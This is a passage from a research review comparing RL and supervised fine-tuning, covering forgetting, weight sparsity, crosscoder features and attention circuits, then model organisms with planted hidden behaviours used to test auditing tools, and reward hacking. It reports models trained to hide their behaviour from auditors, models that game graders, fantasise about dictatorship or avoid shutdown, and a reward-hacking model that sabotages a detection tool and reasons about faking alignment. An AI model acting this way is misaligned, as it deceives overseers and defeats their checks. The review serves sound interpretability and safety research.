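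Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the correct policy closest to the old one, as measured by KL(new‖old). The theorem doesn't fully explain the pattern, because the best predictor of forgetting was KL(old‖new). But in the small network, KL(new‖old) predicted forgetting almost as well.

Huan and colleagues' models fit the pattern. On mathematics questions, the divergence from the starting model was 0.084 after RL and 0.372 after SFT on solutions written without long reasoning. On tests of following instructions, the figures were 0.019 and 0.283.

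*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) examines why RL can cause less forgetting than SFT, even though reward training tends to concentrate a policy on a few outcomes, which would be expected to cause more. The paper uses a simulation where old knowledge and a new task are two separate bell curves. If the policy is a single bell curve, it has to leave the old position to reach the new one, and RL forgets slightly more than SFT. If the policy has two curves, RL can move one to the new task and leave the other almost untouched. SFT also shifts probability from the old curve to the new one, which reduces the overlap with the old knowledge by 0.12. Chen and colleagues argue that language models are more like the two-curve case. They also found less forgetting after RL in experiments with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters.

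### Weights that do not seem to change

RL also seems to change far fewer weights than SFT does. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after each stage of training. RL, which they take to include DPO, left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights that RL changed were spread through nearly all the weight matrices. When they repeated two training runs, letting only those weights change, they got almost the same models.

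Much of this difference comes from rounding. These models store weights in bfloat16, which has only about two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives 3 × 10⁻⁶ as a typical learning rate for RL. With common optimisers, one step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, so the weight would need about 20 steps in the same direction. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, a rate that some SFT studies use, two steps would be enough.

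Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by repeating their training in the more precise float32 format. The models performed identically, but their weight changes were no longer sparse. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also reports that RL updates can alter nearly every weight at full precision while almost none of the bfloat16 values change.

Mukherjee and colleagues also treated any two values within 10⁻⁵ of each other as equal, so a weight near 0.001 could move to the next bfloat16 value and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) corrects for this and still finds a large gap, with typically 0.6% to 18.8% of weights unchanged after SFT and 36% to 92% after RL.

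RL as people usually run it therefore makes smaller changes to the weights. But unchanged bfloat16 values are not good evidence that RL works through a special subnetwork, and an interpretability researcher could not safely ignore the weights whose values stayed the same. A layer's activations can change even if none of its weights do, because its inputs come from layers that have changed.

### Aligning the features of three models

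To compare models' internals, researchers need to know which feature in one corresponds to which in another. A sparse crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder to two or more models. It reads both models' activations on the same token and describes them with a single list of feature strengths, f:

f = ReLU(E_base · a_base + E_tuned · a_tuned + b)

Here a_base and a_tuned are the two models' activations, and the matrices E and the vector b are learned. Each model then has its own decoder, a matrix D that turns the shared list back into that model's activations:

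a_base ≈ D_base · f + c_base and a_tuned ≈ D_tuned · f + c_tuned

Training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero for any one token. Each feature k has one decoder vector per model, and their lengths show how much it contributes to each:

specificity = length of D_tuned,k / (length of D_base,k + length of D_tuned,k)

A feature with equal lengths in the base and tuned models scores 0.5 and is shared. A feature with a length of 0.1 in the base model and 0.9 in the tuned model scores 0.9, so it mostly belongs to the tuned model.

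In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) used this method on SFT and RL copies of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, trained on Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems. They analysed the middle layer of each model. The copies' behaviour differed as in earlier studies. On commonsense questions, for example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before training, 30.1% after SFT and 76.1% after RL.

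Most features scored near 0.5 after either kind of training. After SFT, however, many features scored above 0.8, and a noticeable number scored near 0, meaning that the SFT copy had largely dropped those base-model features. After RL, few features scored in either range. A crosscoder trained on all three models together found many more features specific to the SFT copy than to the RL copy, and a Llama model gave similar results.

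Shi and colleagues also trained a crosscoder at each of five points during fine-tuning. The 50 most distinctive SFT features were largely the same from early on, while the RL features kept changing until near the end. This evidence is weaker because, as they note, the same feature number can refer to different features in separately trained crosscoders.

The crosscoder may exaggerate how many features are new. Its penalty grows with the length of the decoder vectors, so training can shrink a feature's vector for one model to almost nothing even if that model still has the feature. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that when a crosscoder with this kind of penalty labelled features as new to a chat model, most of them were not new. A different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, largely avoided the error. Shi and colleagues used the same kind of penalty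 for both SFT and RL, so the direction of their result may well hold, but the number of new features is uncertain.

The SFT learning rate was also 50 times the RL learning rate, and the SFT data came from a larger model. The extra features could therefore come from larger weight updates or from the larger model's style, rather than from imitation itself.

### Switching features off and on

Shi and colleagues then looked for features that cause RL's gains outside mathematics. They took questions that the RL copy got right and the base model got wrong, drawn from five benchmarks, and selected the features that were more active in the RL copy on all five. This left 50 features for the smaller Qwen model and 16 for the larger one.

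Setting these features to zero in the smaller RL copy made it fail 46.2% of the selected questions on OpenBookQA and 14.0% on SciQ, both science benchmarks. Setting them to a fixed high value in the base model made it answer 36.3% and 38.0% of the questions correctly, respectively. The interventions also affected results on two benchmarks that were not used to choose the features. Shi and colleagues conclude that the base model already had the necessary knowledge and that the features control whether the model uses that knowledge.

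The choice of questions makes this evidence weaker than it looks. The RL copy starts at 100% on them and the base model at 0%, so any disturbance can only lower the first score and raise the second. OpenBookQA has four options per question, so a base model reduced to guessing would get 25% right, which is not much below the 36.3% it reached after the intervention. Shi and colleagues don't report the effect of changing the same number of randomly chosen features, a control like the random vectors that Bush and colleagues used in Sokoban. Results on whole benchmarks would also help, since amplifying the features might spoil answers that the base model already gets right.

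### Attention heads after each kind of training

Crosscoders compare what models represent, whereas circuit analysis compares which components they use. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, studied the attention heads of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after training on science questions. Their method learns a mask with a value m between 0 and 1 for each head:

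new activation = (1 − m) · original activation + m · activation from an altered question

The altered question may, for example, have its answer labels swapped. Training searches for the circuit, which is the smallest set of heads that makes the model give the altered question's answer when their activations are replaced. The group's measure of differential vulnerability identifies heads whose mask values are lower after SFT than after RL by more than a set margin.

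The base model's circuit contained 297 of its 576 heads. The SFT model's circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the base circuit, while the RL model's circuit had about 296 heads and included 68%. In the runs that learned the new task best, the share of the base circuit included after two epochs was 59.0% for SFT and 72.5% for RL.

With circuits this large, some overlap is due to chance. A random set of 265 heads would include 46% of the base circuit on average, and a random set of 296 would include 51%. The RL model's circuit therefore overlaps with the base circuit well above chance, while the SFT model's overlap is only slightly above it. We would also need to know how much the circuit changes between two runs of the method on the same model. If two runs on the base model agreed on only 70% of heads, the RL model would have preserved nearly everything that the method can detect.

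The study by Rojas Nunez and colleagues has other limitations. They started RL from the SFT model, so they compared SFT with SFT followed by RL. If the overlap rose during the RL stage, RL restored some of the base circuit rather than preserving it. They identified the circuits using chemistry questions, the new task, but measured forgetting on other tasks, so the forgotten abilities may not have relied on the lost heads. Their vulnerability measure also counts only heads that SFT weakened more than RL did, so we would need to count the heads that RL weakened more to know how lopsided the effect is.

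Rojas Nunez and colleagues found that their RL model forgot less than their SFT model, even though its outputs had diverged further from the base model's. They take this as a sign that KL divergence may not reliably predict what happens inside a model. Their result doesn't directly contradict that of Shenfeld and colleagues, because they measured the divergence on the old tasks, while Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new one.

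### Reward or the model's own answers

Unlike ordinary SFT, RL trains on the model's own answers and makes wrong answers less probable. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two differences by testing four methods on science questions. One, "1–0 Reinforce", samples answers from the current model and trains only on the correct ones. Another, SimPO, is similar to DPO and learns from recorded pairs of right and wrong answers.

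| Method | Source of answers | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current model | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | Current model | No | Low |
| SimPO | Recordings | Yes | High |
| SFT | Recordings | No | High |

The difference in forgetting came from the source of the training answers. 1–0 Reinforce is SFT on a constantly refreshed set of the model's own correct answers, so imitation need not cause more forgetting than RL. Chen and colleagues also found that SFT caused much less forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each epoch. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference in most of their tests.

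The training answers don't have to come from the current model if they come from a suitable distribution. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train a fresh copy of the starting model on the outputs of an RL-trained model, the copy learned and forgot roughly as much as the RL model had. In the digit task, they calculated the correct labels closest to the starting network's outputs, and a network trained by SFT on those labels forgot even less than one trained by RL. Training on the model's own answers therefore seems to help mainly because it keeps the target close to what the model already does.

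Chen and colleagues also tried SFT on correct answers sampled once from the starting model, and it still caused more forgetting than RL. This doesn't fit neatly with Shenfeld and colleagues' theory, by which these answers come from the nearest distribution to the starting model that is always right. A possible reason is that a dataset contains only a few answers to each question, so repeated training can push the model towards those exact answers, even though they came from a broader distribution. Lowering the learning rate to a tenth reduced the forgetting but also left the model worse at the new task.

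Weight changes provide similar evidence. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own filtered answers left 91.2% of weights unchanged. DPO left 81.4% unchanged in a model that had already trained on similar data, but only about 7% in models that hadn't. Rounding affects all of these counts, and differences in learning rate may explain part of the gap.

Reward still has a role, because a model that trained on all of its own answers with equal weight would get an average update of zero. In 1–0 Reinforce, the reward filters out the worse answers. A teacher that labels the learner's own outputs, as in DAgger, could distinguish better answers from worse ones without a reward. On-policy distillation would test this in a language model, but these studies of forgetting don't include it.

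The experiments that separate the effects of reward and data measured forgetting, output divergence and weight changes, but not features or circuits. We therefore don't know whether SFT on a model's own answers would also produce fewer new features or preserve more attention heads. Researchers could test this with Shi and colleagues' method by adding a copy of the model trained this way to the crosscoder and matching the learning rates. If that copy's features resembled the RL copy's, the data would explain the difference inside the models as well.

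### Reusing an analysis of the starting model

A linear probe trained on the starting model's activations computes the score w · a + b, where a is the activation and w and b are learned. If fine-tuning moves the activation by Δa, the score changes by w · Δa. Only the component of Δa along w affects the score, so a small movement along w can change the probe's classification when a much larger one at right angles to w would not. If every activation moves by the same amount, adjusting b is enough to restore the original scores.

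Huan and colleagues measured how far activations moved on average along their two main directions of variation. On mathematics, the distance was 8.5 after RL and 19.2 after SFT on long reasoning. On other reasoning tasks, the distances were 3.5 and 6.7. On the tasks with little reasoning, where the two copies' scores differed most, they were 36.9 and 38.2, so RL doesn't keep activations in place on every kind of input. These distances don't show whether activations moved along any particular probe's w.

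A feature dictionary learned from the starting model alone, for example by a sparse autoencoder, has no entries for features that appear only after fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that such a dictionary would miss more after SFT on a teacher's answers than after RL. Measuring its reconstruction error on each tuned copy would test this directly. Even if the error were low, the features might no longer have the same effects on behaviour.

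Circuits need the most checking because a component can keep its weights and still matter less if other components take over its role. The head overlaps of 52% and 68% suggest that researchers should repeat the patching after either kind of training, although they may need to revise the circuit less after RL.

These studies tentatively suggest that analysis of the starting model is most likely to hold after training on the model's own answers with small updates, whether through RL or filtered SFT, and least likely to hold after SFT on another model's long reasoning at a high learning rate. Divergence between the outputs of the starting and trained models is a warning sign that takes little compute to measure, but a small divergence doesn't guarantee similar internals.

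The same reasoning applies to extending findings directly from an SFT copy to an RL copy. Findings about features that both copies share with the starting model are the most likely to hold, and a three-model crosscoder can identify those features. Findings about features that only the SFT copy has are a poor guide to the RL copy, even when the two copies score equally well on the task they were trained on.

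None of these studies trained a probe on the starting model and measured its error rate after each kind of training, so we don't know from them whether a probe stays equally reliable after both. Researchers could test this by training four copies of one model: one by RL, one by SFT on a teacher's answers, and two by SFT on the model's own correct answers, with different random seeds. They would stop training each copy at the same score on the new task, then run the unchanged probe on the same texts in all four. The difference between the two seeds would be the baseline. The test should include both familiar and unfamiliar texts, because Huan and colleagues' measurements suggest that a probe could stay accurate on mathematics and fail elsewhere.

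## Hidden behaviours planted in language models to test interpretability tools

To test how reliable an interpretability tool is, researchers need models whose behaviour they already know. They make these "model organisms" by training an ordinary language model to do something unusual, such as bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turns to war. Then they see whether an investigator who has the tool, but doesn't know the behaviour, can identify it. By planting the same behaviour with several training methods, they can also compare the tool's success rate across methods. None of the before-and-after studies of SFT and RL made this comparison.

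Studies from 2026 have compared how well interpretability tools find hidden behaviours planted by several kinds of SFT and by preference training on recorded examples, though not by on-policy RL. A tool's success rate depends heavily on the training method, but models trained by behavioural cloning are not consistently easier to interpret than other models.

### Why most model organisms are clones

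The most direct way to plant a behaviour is transcript distillation, a form of behavioural cloning. A capable model plays an assistant with the planned behaviour, and the organism trains on the resulting conversations. Another common method, synthetic document fine-tuning, uses texts that describe the behaviour, such as invented news articles or test reports. Both methods train the organism on next-token prediction, but in the second it has to learn the behaviour from descriptions instead of copying examples.

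SFT works for almost any behaviour because researchers can write the examples themselves. RL can strengthen a behaviour only after the model has produced it by chance, which is why the untrained Minecraft agent did not learn to collect wood. SFT also takes little compute. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted a behaviour in a model with a billion parameters in about half an hour on one graphics processor.

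The drawback is that the training data contain little except the planted behaviour, whereas an unwanted behaviour that a commercial model learned by accident would probably come from a small part of a long and varied training run.

### Turning activations into words

Most of the tools in these studies can work on activation differences. The researcher runs the same text through the organism and a reference model, usually an earlier checkpoint of the same model, and subtracts one model's activations at a given layer from the other's. The difference, δ, reflects what training changed at that layer.

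The logit lens treats δ as if it came from the last layer. Apart from a normalisation step, it multiplies δ by W, the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token:

logit lens: scores = W · δ

If the top tokens include "cake" and "oven", the training probably had something to do with baking.

Earlier layers may represent a word differently from the last layer, so the Jacobian lens adds a correction. It uses a matrix J, the average derivative of the final activations with respect to the activations at the layer under study. J · δ therefore estimates the effect of δ on the last layer:

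Jacobian lens: scores = W · J · δ

At the last layer, no correction is necessary and the two lenses agree.

Activation-difference steering averages the activation difference δ over many texts and uses the result as the steering vector. If the steering is strong enough, a model organism trained on baking may answer a request for a joke with a recipe.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers insert δ into the oracle's activations and ask in plain English what information δ contains. The answers are easier to use than a list of tokens, but they can be vague or wrong.

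### Traces on unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) tested 33 model organisms (models finetuned to have a planted behaviour) built on seven existing models. The planted behaviours included false beliefs about baking and a habit of giving risky financial advice. The paper calculated δ, the difference in activations between the finetuned and original models, on the first five tokens of 10,000 samples of unrelated text. It then used Patchscope, which inserts δ into a short prompt and records the tokens the model predicts next. Depending on the model and the type of organism, 20% to 80% of the top tokens were relevant to the finetuning data.

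An AI investigator received these tokens and some steered outputs, and could send five prompts to the organism and its reference model. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% when it had 50 prompts but no tools.

The likely cause is that all the training examples share a theme, so the model can lower its loss by representing that theme whatever the text is about. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of each activation along δ with the corresponding part from the reference model. This raised the loss on the training documents, so the constant signal had been helping there. On unrelated text, it lowered the loss in two of the three models tested, which means the signal had been making their predictions worse.

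According to *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, the weight changes from fine-tuning are also concentrated. Keeping only the dominant singular direction of each weight-change matrix, roughly the single pattern that accounts for most of the change, isolates the planted behaviour.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. When the data contained equal amounts of relevant and unrelated text, the investigator's average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the general subject. In one model, adding one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones removed the traces, but that model also learned the false facts less well.

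Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Since chat training usually includes much supervised fine-tuning, the traces seem to come from narrow data rather than from imitation itself.

### Fifty-six models that rarely confess

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, including flattery, made-up citations and a subtle preference for Russian interests. They trained half of the copies on transcripts and half on synthetic documents.

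Many of the organisms initially revealed their behaviour when questioned. Sheshadri and colleagues report confession rates of about 9% after training on transcripts and 51% after training on documents. They then trained the organisms not to confess, some with SFT on answers that revealed nothing and others with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation). KTO resembles DPO but uses separate good and bad examples instead of pairs, so they could also include the original confessions as bad examples. After KTO, confession rates fell to 1% or 2%.

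An AI investigator then questioned each organism, usually with one extra tool at a time, and made ten guesses about its behaviour. Averaged over the tools, at least one guess was right in 51.3% of runs on organisms trained on documents and then with SFT against confessing, compared with 22.2% on organisms trained on transcripts and then with KTO.

The training also affected which tools helped. On the easiest group, tools that use a model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They changed it by less than a point when the organisms were trained on transcripts instead, and they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points on organisms trained with KTO. The best tool overall had the model continue raw text instead of replying in a chat, and used a second model to supply varied prompts. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group, but on the hardest group no tool beat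 plain conversation by more than 2.1 points.

A tool's success rate on one kind of SFT organism can therefore be a poor guide to its success rate even on another kind. But these rates also depend on the investigator using the tool. One organism had learned to write code that passes tests by listing the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming problems in it, but the investigator asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour. Some organisms also showed their behaviours more often than others, which alone may have made them easier to catch.

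### One behaviour, seven training methods

Szablewski and colleagues removed most of that last difference by adjusting the learning rate and the amount of training until every version of a behaviour appeared about equally often. They chose three harmless behaviours: giving false facts about baking cakes (such as an oven temperature of 450°F), favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in answers about military subjects. In organisms built on the open model OLMo, the false facts appeared in 23% to 31% of relevant answers, the preference for Italian food in 9% to 15%, and submarines in 75% to 81%. The behaviours rarely appeared in other answers.

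Six of the seven training methods start from a finished model. They are transcript distillation, synthetic documents and DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, repeats the DPO stage of OLMo's original training with examples of the behaviour included, to approximate how a behaviour might arise during a developer's normal training. These examples make up less than 2.5% of about 378,000 preference pairs. The full set of 61 organisms includes versions built on a Gemma model and repeats with reshuffled or newly generated data.

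In the test of activation oracles, the oracle described δ on 20 prompts unrelated to the behaviour. An AI investigator read the descriptions and named the behaviour it suspected, 240 times per organism. Judges marked 41.1% of these answers correct on average, but only 10.8% for integrated DPO. Integrated DPO scored at or near the bottom for every behaviour and both base models, with steering as well as with oracles.

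The other methods did not rank in a consistent order. The table gives the share of the logit lens's probability on tokens related to the behaviour, at the best of three layers in the OLMo organisms.

| Training method | False cake facts | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed data | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| DPO, unmixed | 0.07% | 0.9% | 20.8% |
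| Transcripts, mixed data | 0.01% | 0.1% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 0.04% | 0.09% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed data | 2.1% | 0.1% | excluded |
| Documents, unmixed | 2.4% | 0.04% | excluded |

Training on documents gave the highest score for cakes, integrated DPO gave the highest for Italian food, and training on transcripts gave the highest for submarines. Many of the small scores are no higher than those the researchers got when scoring organisms for behaviours the organisms lacked. The researchers excluded the organisms trained on documents about submarines, because an investigator could often identify the behaviour from their ordinary outputs.

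Chance differences between training runs don't seem to explain these results. Szablewski and colleagues repeated the cake training twice with the data in a different order, and the scores changed much less than they did between methods. But the tools generally did poorly on the cake organisms, so this check is weaker than it would be for a behaviour the tools could identify more easily.

Changing the data had a larger effect. When the researchers generated new examples of the submarine behaviour, the resulting model organisms were harder to interpret with the logit lens and steering, even though they were trained with the same methods and showed the behaviour about as often. Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide a behaviour from the oracles. It lowered their accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This doesn't fit with Minder and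 colleagues' results.

Access to a reference model also affected the results. For the Italian-food organisms, the oracles' accuracy varied widely between methods when they received activation differences, but was roughly constant when they received only the organism's activations.

Matching the organisms on behaviour required different training settings. For the OLMo organisms, integrated DPO used a learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, while one of the document-trained versions used a rate 20 times as high. Ordinary examples outnumbered examples of the behaviour by about 40 to 1 or more in integrated DPO, compared with 1 to 1 in the mixed versions. Either difference could explain integrated DPO's low oracle and steering scores. The DPO objective alone is a less likely cause, because DPO on a finished model uses the same objective and often produced more readable organisms.

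### Clones of the organisms

Szablewski and colleagues also used their organisms as teachers. They had each one answer prompts related to its behaviour, then trained a fresh student model on those answers by SFT until the student showed the behaviour about as often as its teacher. Teachers and students always came from different base models. A student that shares its teacher's base model can pick up the teacher's traits even from apparently meaningless data, such as lists of numbers.

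The oracles averaged 16.3% accuracy on these students, compared with 41.1% on the directly trained organisms. Accuracy on the students was 28.9% when the teacher had learned from transcripts, 21.7% when it had learned from documents and 5.6% when it had learned by DPO. Students of teachers trained by ordinary DPO were typically even harder to interpret than organisms made by integrated DPO, which takes about four hours on four large processors.

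Distillation of this kind is itself cloning, and the students were trained in the same way as the model organisms that learned from transcripts. Training with the same loss produced some of the easiest models to interpret in the study and some of the hardest, so a cloned model isn't necessarily easy to interpret.

The difference probably comes from the training data. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained model organisms are easy to interpret partly because their training examples are written in an unnatural style. A student model learns from its teacher's normal answers, so it doesn't pick up that style.

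The behaviour may also be more diluted in the students' training data. Every transcript used for direct training showed the behaviour, but the researchers didn't filter the teachers' answers, so an Italian-food teacher's preference would appear in only about one in eight of the answers used to train its student.

Distillation doesn't always make a behaviour harder to read. Szablewski and colleagues distilled another group of students from ordinary models that had only been instructed to show the behaviour, and left the instruction out of the training data. The oracles still did well on these students. This comparison is less clean, because some of these students also showed the behaviour in unrelated answers or made it obvious in their normal outputs.

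### Damage to the rest of the model

A model organism can differ from a normal model in more than the planted behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, compared organisms with their base models on general knowledge, chat quality and reasoning style. To measure style, they had a language model read solutions to school mathematics problems and guess whether the organism or its base model had written each one. The style score is 2(1 − a), capped at 1, where a is the share of correct guesses. It is 1 if the guesses are no better than chance and 0 if they are all correct.

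Researchers used DPO to retrain 80 model organisms from Pando, an existing suite. The original organisms had learned by SFT to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, according to a hidden rule. Before retraining, their chat quality averaged 85.7% of the base model's, and their style score averaged 0.467, which corresponds to about 77% correct guesses. DPO significantly improved both scores, as well as general knowledge.

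The format of the training answers may cause some of the damage. One of the released model organisms, trained to answer only "yes" or "no", gave no reasons for its decision when the researchers asked.

Wang and colleagues then applied nine tools to both versions of each organism. The logit lens improved most on the organisms that had recovered most in general knowledge and chat quality. Changes in the validation scores accounted for a further 25% of the variation in how much the lens improved.

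They also trained new organisms to show biases in medical questions, such as recommending aggressive treatment for young patients. Again, DPO did less damage than SFT, especially to medical accuracy. But their version of DPO included an extra imitation term, so the comparison is between pure cloning and a mixture of cloning and preference training. The bias towards aggressive treatment appeared in 63% of relevant answers with this term and only 17% without it.

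Tan, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Your model organisms might be fried*, found similar damage in other public model organisms. Most had less coherent preferences and were worse at following instructions than their base models, even when they did well on a test of general knowledge.

Some AuditBench organisms also repeated their training data without being asked. In a smaller set built on Qwen and trained on documents, 15.2% of 18,584 outputs mentioned the fictional model or company from those documents. In a sample of these outputs, 41% of the mentions were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also stated the hidden behaviour as fact, or roughly one in 32 of all outputs. If the Llama organisms do the same, this may help explain why raw text completion worked so well on the ones trained on documents.

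Two replies to the post dispute the description "fried". In one, an AuditBench developer says that the Qwen organisms' reasoning format broke because they were deliberately trained without reasoning, and that the main results used Llama. The other argues that the organisms still do about as well as before when used as assistants, and that the real problem is that their behaviours are too conspicuous to make a hard test.

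Part of the damage may come from training on another model's words. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) had either GPT-4.1 or the student model itself rewrite the same set of answers to give explicit reasons for a trait. Training on the student's own rewrites preserved more of its accuracy on difficult science questions but planted the trait less strongly. This fits the earlier evidence that a model forgets less when it trains on its own answers.

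The same kind of damage could have affected the distilled students in Szablewski and colleagues' study, because these models learned from another model's answers. The researchers checked that the students wrote coherently, but that test would miss subtler damage. The students may be hard to interpret partly because they are damaged, and not only because they resemble naturally trained models.

### Whether realistic organisms are harder to read

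The two main studies seem to disagree. Szablewski and colleagues found that planting a behaviour more realistically usually makes it harder to read, while Wang and colleagues found that model organisms closer to their base models are often easier to read.

Szablewski and colleagues varied how the behaviour entered the model, while Wang and colleagues measured what else the training changed. Both can be right, because these are different aspects of realism. Narrow training can leave a constant signal that makes a tool look more reliable than it would be on a naturally trained model. It can also damage the representations that a lens depends on, making the lens look less reliable.

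The two findings also involve different tools, as the low scores for integrated DPO are clearest with oracles and steering, whereas Wang and colleagues' result concerns the logit lens. The Italian-food organisms fit both findings, because integrated DPO was hard to read with oracles but scored highest with the logit lens.

Wang and colleagues also re-analysed 19 of the organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The logit lens's performance correlated with general knowledge (0.76) and chat quality (0.61). This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the 19 organisms cover only three behaviours. The submarine organisms had by far the highest logit-lens scores, and they needed less training than the cake organisms under every comparable method that started from a finished model. If less training also meant less damage, differences between the behaviours alone could produce these correlations.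 The Pando experiment avoids this problem because it compares two versions of each organism with the same hidden rule.

In the medical organisms, the relationship can be positive or negative. Among those with a racial bias, higher medical accuracy was associated with more bias-related tokens under the Jacobian lens (correlation 0.49). Among those with a gender bias, higher chat quality was associated with fewer of these tokens (correlation −0.40).

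All of these results are correlations, but Wang and colleagues' method for reducing damage could provide a causal test. It averages the weights of the organism and its base model:

merged weights = (1 − q) · base weights + q · organism weights

In one medical organism, reducing q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as frequent as before. The organism at 0.8 has the same training history and behaviour as at 1, but its weights are closer to the base model's. If a tool worked better at 0.8 than at 1, that closeness would be a likely cause.

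### Behaviours learned from reward

None of these suites includes a behaviour that a model learned through on-policy RL. DPO and KTO train on recorded answers, and in the earlier experiments on forgetting, how much a model forgot depended on the source of the answers. Results for DPO organisms are therefore weak evidence about RL. Szablewski and colleagues list RL among the sources of behaviour they didn't test, and suggest that it may leave a different kind of trace.

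Their results and those of Wang and colleagues suggest different predictions for RL. If readable traces come from training examples in an unnatural style, model organisms trained with RL should be hard to read with oracles and steering, because they learn from their own answers. But if damage causes the logit lens to fail, the lens should work better on these organisms, because RL tends to keep a model closer to its starting point. RL on a narrow set of prompts could still leave a constant signal. A model that earns reward only for mentioning submarines might learn to represent submarines whatever the subject.

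Models that learned to cheat through RL are the nearest existing examples, but they don't come with matched versions made by other methods. The submarine behaviour would suit a controlled test because OLMo mentions submarines in 20.7% of its answers about military subjects before any special training. In a group of eight answers, there is an 84% chance that at least one mentions them, so RL would have something to reward from the start. For Italian food, where the initial rate is 3.0%, the chance is only 22%.

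Researchers could train OLMo with GRPO until it mentioned submarines as often as the existing organisms do, then apply the same tools. They could also train two new students, one built on OLMo and one on Gemma, to imitate the RL organism's answers. If the OLMo student were as hard to interpret as its teacher, the source of the answers would probably matter more than the reward. If only the Gemma student were hard to interpret, the existing students' low scores might come from the change of base model rather than from distillation.

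## Cheating learned from examples and cheating learned from reward

Researchers have taught language models to cheat both by showing them examples of it and by letting them earn reward for it.

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how the score is calculated to score well without doing what the task's designer intended. Unlike the CoinRun agent, which went wrong only when the coin moved, a reward hacker does something unwanted during training and still scores well. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes this behaviour as routine in current systems, with examples such as training on the test set and playing down problems in finished work.

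Learning to cheat on a test may change how a model behaves elsewhere, which would be more serious than the cheating itself. The effect may depend on whether the model learned to cheat from examples or from reward.

### Copying harmless cheats

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) used imitation. They wrote over a thousand examples of cheating on short, low-stakes tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. They included the grading method in each prompt, and each example answer scored well by that method but ignored the task's obvious purpose. They used SFT to train GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and two Qwen3 models on these examples, and compared them with copies trained on ordinary answers to the same prompts.

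The cheating spread to new tasks. The fine-tuned models preferred less knowledgeable graders when given a choice, and when asked to write their own reward function, they produced one that gave them high marks. GPT-4.1 also changed in ways unrelated to scores. In some answers, it described fantasies of setting up a dictatorship, encouraged a user to poison her husband, or tried to avoid shutdown. The training examples contained none of this behaviour. Models fine-tuned on insecure code or harmful advice show a similar pattern, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

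Taylor and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary, partly because real models don't usually learn to cheat from a thousand written examples.

### Cheating that pays

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, came closer to how cheating arises in practice. They told a pretrained model about some ways to cheat, either in a prompt or through synthetic documents like those used to build model organisms. They then trained it by RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's training runs, choosing tasks with flaws that the cheats could exploit.

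The model learned to cheat, and its scores on tests of misalignment rose at about the same time. In one test, the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about pretending to be aligned.

Ordinary safety training with chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but the misalignment persisted in agentic tasks. Preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during RL that cheating was acceptable all worked better. The last measure, called inoculation prompting, reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% even though the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases.

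The proposed explanation for why permission helps is that pretraining links cheating with bad character, so reinforcing cheating also reinforces bad character, and permission breaks the link. Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that a character is malicious. Malicious characters cheat 90% of the time, and decent ones cheat 5% of the time when cheating is forbidden. One instance of cheating then multiplies the odds of malice by 18, which raises its probability from 1% to about 15%. If decent characters also cheat 90% of the time when they have permission, the probability stays at 1%.

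*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced both the spread of misalignment and the benefit of inoculation prompting, averaging four or five RL runs in each condition. It also tried to change the association itself by fine-tuning the model on synthetic documents before RL, but this did not prevent the misalignment, even though the model appeared to accept the documents' claims. Documents did affect what the model learned from RL when they introduced a new association instead of overriding an old one.

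### Two results that agree but do not match

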